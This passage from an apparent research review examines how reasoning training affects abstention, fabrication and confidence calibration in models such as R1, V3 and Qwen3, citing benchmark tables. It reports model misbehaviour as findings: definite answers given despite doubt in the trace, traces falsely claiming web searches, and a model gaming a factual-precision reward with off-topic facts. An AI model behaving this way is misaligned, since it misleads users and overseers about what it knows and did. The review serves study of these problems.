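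OpenAI's o1 did not abstain steadily less as reasoning effort increased. On science questions with missing context, it abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. Its abstention rates on two math sets changed by no more than 3 percentage points. OpenAI does not disclose how the effort setting works, so this test is less controlled than cutting off s1.1's reasoning trace.

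In DeclineCraft, Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models with thinking off and on. When models answered from memory, thinking significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention in eight of them, by an average of 14 points, and significantly raised it in none. When they were given retrieved documents, the effect varied by model.

Most of the lost abstentions became denials that the thing in question existed. When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B with thinking on replied that the game had no such item and that it would therefore give 0 armour points. The item exists and gives 4. Thakur and colleagues treat such a reply as a failure because the model had no basis for denying that the item existed. Their conclusion about thinking changes under a more lenient rule that counts these denials as abstentions, so part of the measured effect depends on the scoring rule.

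### V3 and R1 on unanswerable questions

Liang and colleagues also tested V3 and R1, which allows a more direct check of whether R1 abstains less than the chat model built on the same base. Their prompt told the models that they could abstain. The questions came from their own test set, from SelfAware, and from Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice collection from which they removed the "I don't know" option.

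| Share of questions on which the model abstained | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test, unanswerable | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| Abstain-QA, unanswerable | 31.2% | 9.1% |
| SelfAware, unanswerable | 72.1% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-Test, answerable | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Abstain-QA, answerable | 4.3% | 0.2% |

R1 abstained less than V3 in every row. The 8-point gap on SelfAware has a margin of error of about 4 points. The gap on Abstain-QA is much larger and comes mainly from two of the dataset's three parts. On questions about people, places and works of varying fame, V3 abstained on 56.4% of the unanswerable items and R1 on 13.4%. On academic questions, the rates were 18.8% for V3 and 0% for R1.

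These results differ from those on AA-Omniscience, where V3 already guessed so often that R1 could not guess much more. V3 abstained on nearly three-quarters of the SelfAware questions, so R1 had room to answer more often.

R1 is therefore more inclined than V3 to always answer, at least on questions like these. The comparison does not establish which part of R1's training caused this, because imitation alone can reduce abstention, as it did in the distilled models in AbstentionBench.

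### Accuracy with imitation, reinforcement learning or both

A different comparison suggests that the combination of training stages matters more than outcome rewards alone. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups released reasoning models by how their developers trained them. It compares each model's share of correct answers with that of a related model without reasoning, on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of factual questions.

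| Comparison | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation, then reinforcement learning** | | |
| V3 → R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| **Reinforcement learning only** | | |
| MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
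| Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| **Distillation only** | | |
| Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
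| Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

Accuracy rose on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA in all four models that had imitation training followed by reinforcement learning. Two of the four SimpleQA gains are within sampling error, but all four TriviaQA gains exceed it. In models trained with reinforcement learning or distillation alone, accuracy fell in most comparisons, and the average of the two scores fell for every one of these models.

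Yao and colleagues describe lower accuracy as more hallucination, but abstentions and unfinished responses also lower accuracy. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45.4% to 15.5%, a drop too large to be mostly forgotten facts. Yao and colleagues found that models trained only with reinforcement learning often repeated the same flawed line of thought or gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning, and a model can do either while the fact is still stored in its weights.

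The three groups also use different baselines. In the group that improved, three of the four comparisons use a chat model or the same model with thinking off. The comparisons for reinforcement learning alone, and most of those for distillation alone, use a base model given three worked examples in its prompt. This could explain part of the difference between the groups. The developers also chose different data, model sizes and amounts of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the order of the stages.

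R1-Zero scored higher than V3 on SimpleQA, so reinforcement learning without prior imitation does not always damage factual accuracy. The smaller models in the table may have lost accuracy because of unstable training or repetitive output rather than the reward itself.

The table also compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 7.4% on SimpleQA and 63.0% on TriviaQA. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from the base with only reinforcement learning, scored 5.9% and 58.5%. Both scored below the base model, so neither distillation nor outcome rewards can explain all of the loss in accuracy.

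### Invented claims before and after an answer-only reward

Chemistry allows a more direct measurement of fabrication, because a program can check whether a molecule contains the parts a model mentions. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) followed a reasoning model called Chem-R through its training. The tasks included drawing a molecule from a description and working out which ingredients could produce it.

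Li and colleagues used a program to extract each claim in the reasoning trace about a functional group, a small arrangement of atoms such as a carboxylic acid. They counted a claim as fabricated if the group did not appear in the question, the model's own answer or, where the task had one, the reference answer. A chemist checked 257 extracted claims and found that the program had extracted 96.9% of them correctly.

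| Stage | Type of training | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 34.7% |
| After chemistry examples | Imitation | 22.1% |
| Chem-R | GRPO, rewarding the answer only | 22.6% |
| Chem-R-Faithful | GRPO, also checking claims | 4.3% |

The answer-only reward left the fabrication rate almost unchanged, which is evidence against the claim that outcome rewards always make a model fabricate more. Imitation training reduced fabrication by more than a third, so its effect also depends on the text the model imitates.

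An answer-only reward ignores the trace, so it would reduce fabrication only if fabricated claims tended to produce wrong answers. In Chem-R, when the model had to draw a molecule from a description, the correlation between fabrication and correctness was close to zero, and about 31% of its exactly correct responses contained at least one fabricated claim.

For the final stage, Li and colleagues changed the reward so that a correct answer earned its accuracy points only if the trace contained no detected fabrication. The rate fell to 4.3% with no measurable loss on the reported tasks. A control that continued the answer-only reward for the same number of steps would rule out extra training as the cause, but the earlier answer-only stage makes that explanation unlikely.

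Part of the improvement may come from a shortcut. Chem-R wrote its complete answer inside the trace in 14% of cases, and Chem-R-Faithful did so in 22%. Li and colleagues note that the model may be choosing a structure early so that its later claims can match it, in which case the claims would be accurate but would not be the reasons for the answer.

The study covers one line of models and counts statements in traces, which users may never read. It therefore does not test whether answer-only rewards make summaries or final answers less faithful.

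Experiments with images show how a reward for correct final answers can reinforce invented reasoning. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads text and images, on geometry problems. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a blank image or a diagram from another problem. The model had to guess or invent the missing visual information, but a correct final answer still earned the full reward.

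Accuracy on normal problems rose anyway, and in some cases training on damaged inputs matched or beat ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some rewarded responses contained sound textual reasoning despite the invented visual details. Their result confirms that outcome-based training can reward fabrication when the answer happens to be right. The rise in accuracy does not show whether the model fabricated more often after training, and the chemistry result suggests that it would not necessarily do so.

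### Reinforcement learning with a reward for factual answers

Chen and colleagues, who had found lower factual precision in R1 and QwQ-32B than in the chat models built on the same bases, tested a different reward on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Changing the reward should not help if reinforcement learning or long reasoning traces make models less factual by themselves. The training data was about 7,000 synthetic questions that call for factual answers, 3,000 for imitation and 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

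In the imitation stage, the starting model generated ten responses to each question, each with a reasoning trace. Chen and colleagues kept the response with the highest factual precision and trained the model to reproduce it. This stage differs from distillation because the model learned from its own responses.

They then applied GRPO with a reward for the final answer:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

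F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a language model picks the answer over one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ controls how much detail counts, and μ controls how much relevance counts. The main run used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 50 would earn 30/51, or 0.59, before the relevance bonus. Leaving out the 20 unsupported claims would raise that to 30/31, or 0.97.

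This reward gives credit for omitting a doubtful detail, which a right-or-wrong reward does not. The table averages the results over the same six question sets that Chen and colleagues had used for R1 and QwQ-32B.

| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
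| After imitation and direct preference optimisation | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| After imitation and GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GRPO raised precision by 12.2 points beyond imitation and produced more supported claims. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 per answer in the starting model to 10.8. The finished model still wrote a reasoning trace before each answer, so a model can use reasoning traces and be trained with GRPO without its long answers becoming less factual. However, almost half of the total gain came from imitation. Direct preference optimisation reached nearly the same precision, but its answers were less useful.

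The reward needed a relevance term because models could otherwise earn it without answering the question. In an early run, a model responded to a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then listing facts about immigration law. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only factual precision, the model reached 69.7% precision, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the starting model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail, but not relevance, raised precision to 74.5% and lowered the preference rate to 36.9%.

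Chen and colleagues used versions of VeriScore both to calculate the reward and to evaluate the result, although different language models did the checking. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the trained model choosing claims that VeriScore tends to accept.

Chen and colleagues also did not train the same starting model, with the same imitation data and GRPO settings, on a reward for correct mathematical answers, which would have isolated the effect of the reward most clearly. Their result shows that reinforcement learning can make long answers more factual when the reward measures factuality, but not that a mathematical outcome reward would have made this model less factual. It also does not show whether their reward would stop a model from adding true background to a summary, since search results would support the added claims.

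## Evidence on confidence, from reasoning traces and stated certainty

A reasoning model can make more false statements than the chat model built on the same base without being more confident about them. It might mark its doubtful answers as doubtful, which would let readers discount them. Researchers therefore have to measure confidence separately from accuracy to test whether outcome rewards teach models to fabricate with confidence.

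"Confidence" can mean a definite tone, a stated probability or the model's internal uncertainty. When a user asks for an obscure chemist's birthday and the model replies "4 May" without a hedge, its tone is definite. If the user asks how likely that date is to be right, the model might state 60%. If it gives 4 May in only three of ten attempts, its internal uncertainty is high. Training could change any one of these without changing the other two.

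### Doubtful traces and definite answers

In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues normally had the judge read only a model's final answer. When they also gave it the reasoning traces of R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, it found more expressions of uncertainty about unanswerable questions. The models had expressed doubt in their reasoning and then given definite answers, though the paper's discussion gives no figure for how often.

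Researchers removed the details needed to answer a question about how fast the top of a sliding ladder was moving when it was 3 metres above the ground. The reasoning trace from s1.1 included repeated statements that the ladder's length was missing, along with attempts to use lengths of 5 and 6 metres. The model then answered "6*sqrt(2)", one of the multiple-choice options, without a caveat. Another question, in full, was "How many bolts in total does it take?" The trace started with a statement that more context was needed, but later included a reference to an earlier conversation about the Golden Gate Bridge that had never happened, and the final answer was 1,000,000.

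The test procedure may have increased the contrast. The bolts trace breaks off mid-sentence and the ladder trace stops without a conclusion, apparently because both had reached the benchmark's limit on thinking. The benchmark therefore cued the model for a final answer before it had finished reasoning.

The *FlagEval Findings Report* gives rates of several kinds of undesirable behaviour for DeepSeek's models. It used GPT-4.1-mini to check the traces and answers for these behaviours on 39 questions about rare facts, each asked four times.

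| Behaviour | R1-0528 | V3.1, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Level of certainty differs between trace and answer | 14.1% | 12.2% |
| Trace suggests a guess, not a real solution | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| Answer differs from the trace's conclusion | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Reasoning is clearly redundant | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Trace claims a web search that never happened | 1.3% | 0.0% |

About 22 of R1-0528's 156 responses (14.1%) had a detected mismatch in certainty between the trace and the answer. The model answered wrongly about 39 times, so at least 17 of its wrong answers had no detected mismatch. In most of those cases the trace was probably as definite as the answer, because R1-0528 hardly ever declined a question.

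The mismatch varies greatly with the task. For R1-0528, it was 14.5% on university course questions and 57.9% on word puzzles, and for V3.1 it was 17.5% and 80.0%. It also varies between developers and releases. On the rare-fact questions, the mismatch rate was 83.6% for the original Qwen3-235B and 17.2% for its July 2025 update. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 2.6%, which the *FlagEval Findings Report* attributes largely to consistent overconfidence. In about 40% of Gemini's responses, the reasoning summary included a false claim to have searched the web.

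These rates cannot show whether R1 is more falsely definite than V3, because V3, as a chat model, writes no separate trace to compare with its answer.

### Repeated mistakes and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues looked for two faults in wrong answers to questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. In "flaw repetition", a model appears to try different approaches but keeps following the same mistaken idea. In "think-answer mismatch", its final answer does not match its reasoning trace. They used Qwen3-32B to judge whether each fault was present.

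| Model (training) | Flaw repetition: SimpleQA, TriviaQA | Mismatch: SimpleQA, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (imitation, then reinforcement learning) | 5.6%, 5.8% | 1.0%, 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 17.8%, 14.7% | 4.6%, 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (distillation only) | 9.7%, 17.9% | 1.0%, 1.7% |

The paper gives the distilled model's size as 7 billion parameters in one place and 32 billion in another, so the last row is uncertain. Even for DeepMath-Zero, more than three-quarters of the wrong answers had neither fault.

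In a mismatch between trace and answer, doubt stated in the trace can also disappear from the answer. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz group, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace and added that it was "not entirely confident". Its answer then named Fred Hager, with no hedge. Flaw repetition can end without a valid answer. In an example from Yao and colleagues, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented line of television dialogue until it ran out of space. This lowers measured accuracy, but it doesn't give the user a confident false answer.

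### How far to trust a trace

A reasoning trace is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. As Yu and colleagues point out, the trace is text that the model generates, and it may not record the computation behind the answer. A trace can agree with the answer even if the model reached that answer in some other way. To find out whether a passage in the trace affected the answer, researchers have to change the passage and see whether the answer changes too.

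Expressions of doubt in a trace can also be stylistic. When the AbstentionBench judge also read the traces, it wrongly counted more responses to answerable questions as abstentions, especially for s1.1, whose developers had designed it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that reflection in a trace mostly confirms the model's first answer and rarely changes it. A definite answer after a hesitant trace therefore does not prove that the model concealed real uncertainty.

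### Internal uncertainty

Repeated sampling avoids having to interpret what a model writes about its own certainty. Yao and colleagues had models answer each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then calculated the expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

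Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The calculation groups answers into bands by confidence and weights each band's gap by its share of the answers. If a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 answers with 65% confidence, of which 55% are right, its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

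| Base model → reasoning model | Training | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.146 → 0.120 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.114 → 0.156 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation only | 0.112 → 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | Distillation only | 0.110 → 0.183 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that calibration improves with the full training sequence and worsens with either part alone. They base this on only one or two models for each type of training, all compared with base models rather than with chat models built on the same base.

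The largest increase in calibration error occurred in Qwen3-14B, which had no reinforcement learning of its own. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose slightly, so the most likely explanation is that its answers became more consistent without becoming correspondingly more accurate. DeepMath-Zero's accuracy fell by 20 points after its training, but its calibration error rose by only 0.042. If the base model was already overconfident, agreement between the ten answers must have fallen too, which is inconsistent with confident fabrication.

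A probe is a classifier trained to detect uncertainty from a network's internal state. When a model reads a question, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Yao and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question and trained a probe to predict from it whether the model would answer correctly. If such a probe works on questions held back from its training, the hidden state contains information about whether the answer is likely to be correct, even if the reply expresses no doubt.

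They report that probe accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in two models that had the full training sequence. It fell by 16 points in a distilled model, and by 20 and 38 points in two models trained with reinforcement learning alone. They interpret the falls as a loss of information about uncertainty. However, nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the TriviaQA accuracies given earlier in the paper. One of them, 15.5%, is also implausible for a classifier with two options, since reversing its predictions would make it right 84.5% of the time. The table probably contains the wrong numbers, so it does not support any conclusion about what information the models encode. Hu and colleagues' survey of reasoning models cites other probing studies that found information about correctness in particular layers.

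### Confidence stated as a probability

The best evidence that reasoning models are not especially overconfident comes from asking them how sure they are. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Each model was prompted to answer, assess its own confidence step by step, and choose one of ten bands from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

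They measured calibration error, the Brier score, and AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The reasoning model was better on all three measures in 33 of 36 comparisons.

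That count includes QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on, whose published figures are identical in every column of two tables, so one set is probably a copying error. Without these two models, 21 of 24 comparisons still favour reasoning. The next table omits both models and covers two sets of factual questions.

| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: calibration error |
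|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 51.7% | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trace ended immediately | 69.7% | 0.150 | 45.7% | 0.359 |
| GLM-4-32B | 81.4% | 0.084 | 64.0% | 0.246 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 82.4% | 0.029 | 57.0% | 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B-Instruct | 71.5% | 0.130 | 51.1% | 0.302 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 68.7% | 0.104 | 45.2% | 0.288 |

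On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models in the table were better calibrated than their counterparts despite being less accurate, so better accuracy does not fully explain better calibration. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct placed more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence bands, although only 72% were right. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used a wider range of confidence levels but rarely went below 55%, which is too high for many of the NonambigQA questions.

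The distilled model's advantage depended on its trace. When Yoon and colleagues ended the trace immediately, its calibration error was higher than the chat model's on both sets. They also edited its TriviaQA traces and had the model state its confidence again. Removing the explicit assessment of confidence raised the calibration error only from 0.042 to 0.063, while removing alternatives and backtracking raised it to 0.161. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised it to 0.109 but improved AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. These hedging words had lowered the model's stated confidence without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones.

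Similar reasoning also improved calibration in chat models. With three of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces as examples in the prompt, GLM-4-32B's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Considering other answers helped, but making reasoning models write more by adding "Wait" to the end of their traces did not reliably improve calibration further.

### Rewards that ignore or score confidence

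An outcome reward gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, it earns an average of 0.6 points whether the model claims to be 10% or 100% sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score, and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

reward = c − (q − c)²

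Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The table shows the average reward for an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

| Stated confidence | Outcome reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This does not hold for every way of scoring confidence. With a logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

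RLCR does not teach a model to abstain, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right still earns slightly more than zero reward on average if the model states 5% confidence. The reward therefore favours guessing with accurately stated confidence, whereas a penalty for errors would favour "I don't know".

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO, using either an outcome reward or RLCR. In one experiment, they trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two passages, and removed neither, one or both of those passages. In the other, they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each model on its training task and on several others, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

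| Training | Trained task: accuracy | Trained task: calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA experiment** | | | | |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| **Mathematics experiment** | | | | |
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
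| Outcome reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

In both experiments, the outcome reward improved calibration on the trained task and made it worse elsewhere. On HotpotQA, calibration improved even though the reward appears to have raised the model's already excessive confidence to near certainty. The base model's average stated confidence was at most about 93%. The trained model had a calibration error of 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers, and an AUROC of 0.50, which are exactly the scores it would get if it always claimed 100% confidence.

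This is the most direct evidence that outcome rewards can make a model overconfident, but it does not show that they make it fabricate more. Damani and colleagues introduce the problem as both poor calibration and more incorrect answers, but accuracy on the other tasks rose slightly in one experiment and by almost five points in the other. The outcome-reward model had also not been trained to state its confidence. When they prompted the HotpotQA version to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on the other tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the base model's.

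After training with the outcome reward, the model still had some internal information about which answers were right, at least on HotpotQA. Its stated confidence there was uninformative, but the average probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.72. The AUROC was only 0.60 on other tasks, and 0.52, close to chance, on mathematics after the mathematical training.

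RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On other tasks, the error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the other tasks, still far below the outcome-reward model's.

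### Why the studies disagree

Yoon and colleagues found reasoning models better calibrated than chat models, while Damani and colleagues found that training on an outcome reward made a model more overconfident. Both findings can be true because the comparisons differed. Damani and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward by starting from a base model, whereas Yoon and colleagues compared finished reasoning models with chat models that were already overconfident. Damani and colleagues' model also reasoned very little after training on the outcome reward. It used an average of only 92 tokens on a HotpotQA question, too few for much exploration of alternatives, which was what improved calibration in the larger models that Yoon and colleagues studied.

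The choice of measure matters too. Yao and colleagues measured agreement between repeated answers on TriviaQA and found that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was slightly worse calibrated than its base. Yoon and colleagues measured stated probabilities on the same benchmark and found that a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was much better calibrated than a chat model. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times counts as certain by agreement, even if its stated probability is only 60%.

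According to Damani and colleagues, Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models can become more overconfident when they reason more deeply, although introspection sometimes improved their calibration. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that forcing longer traces did not consistently produce gains.

Neither Yoon and colleagues nor Damani and colleagues compared V3 with R1 or measured confidence in summaries. The claims R1 adds to summaries are usually true, so better calibration would not prevent most of them.
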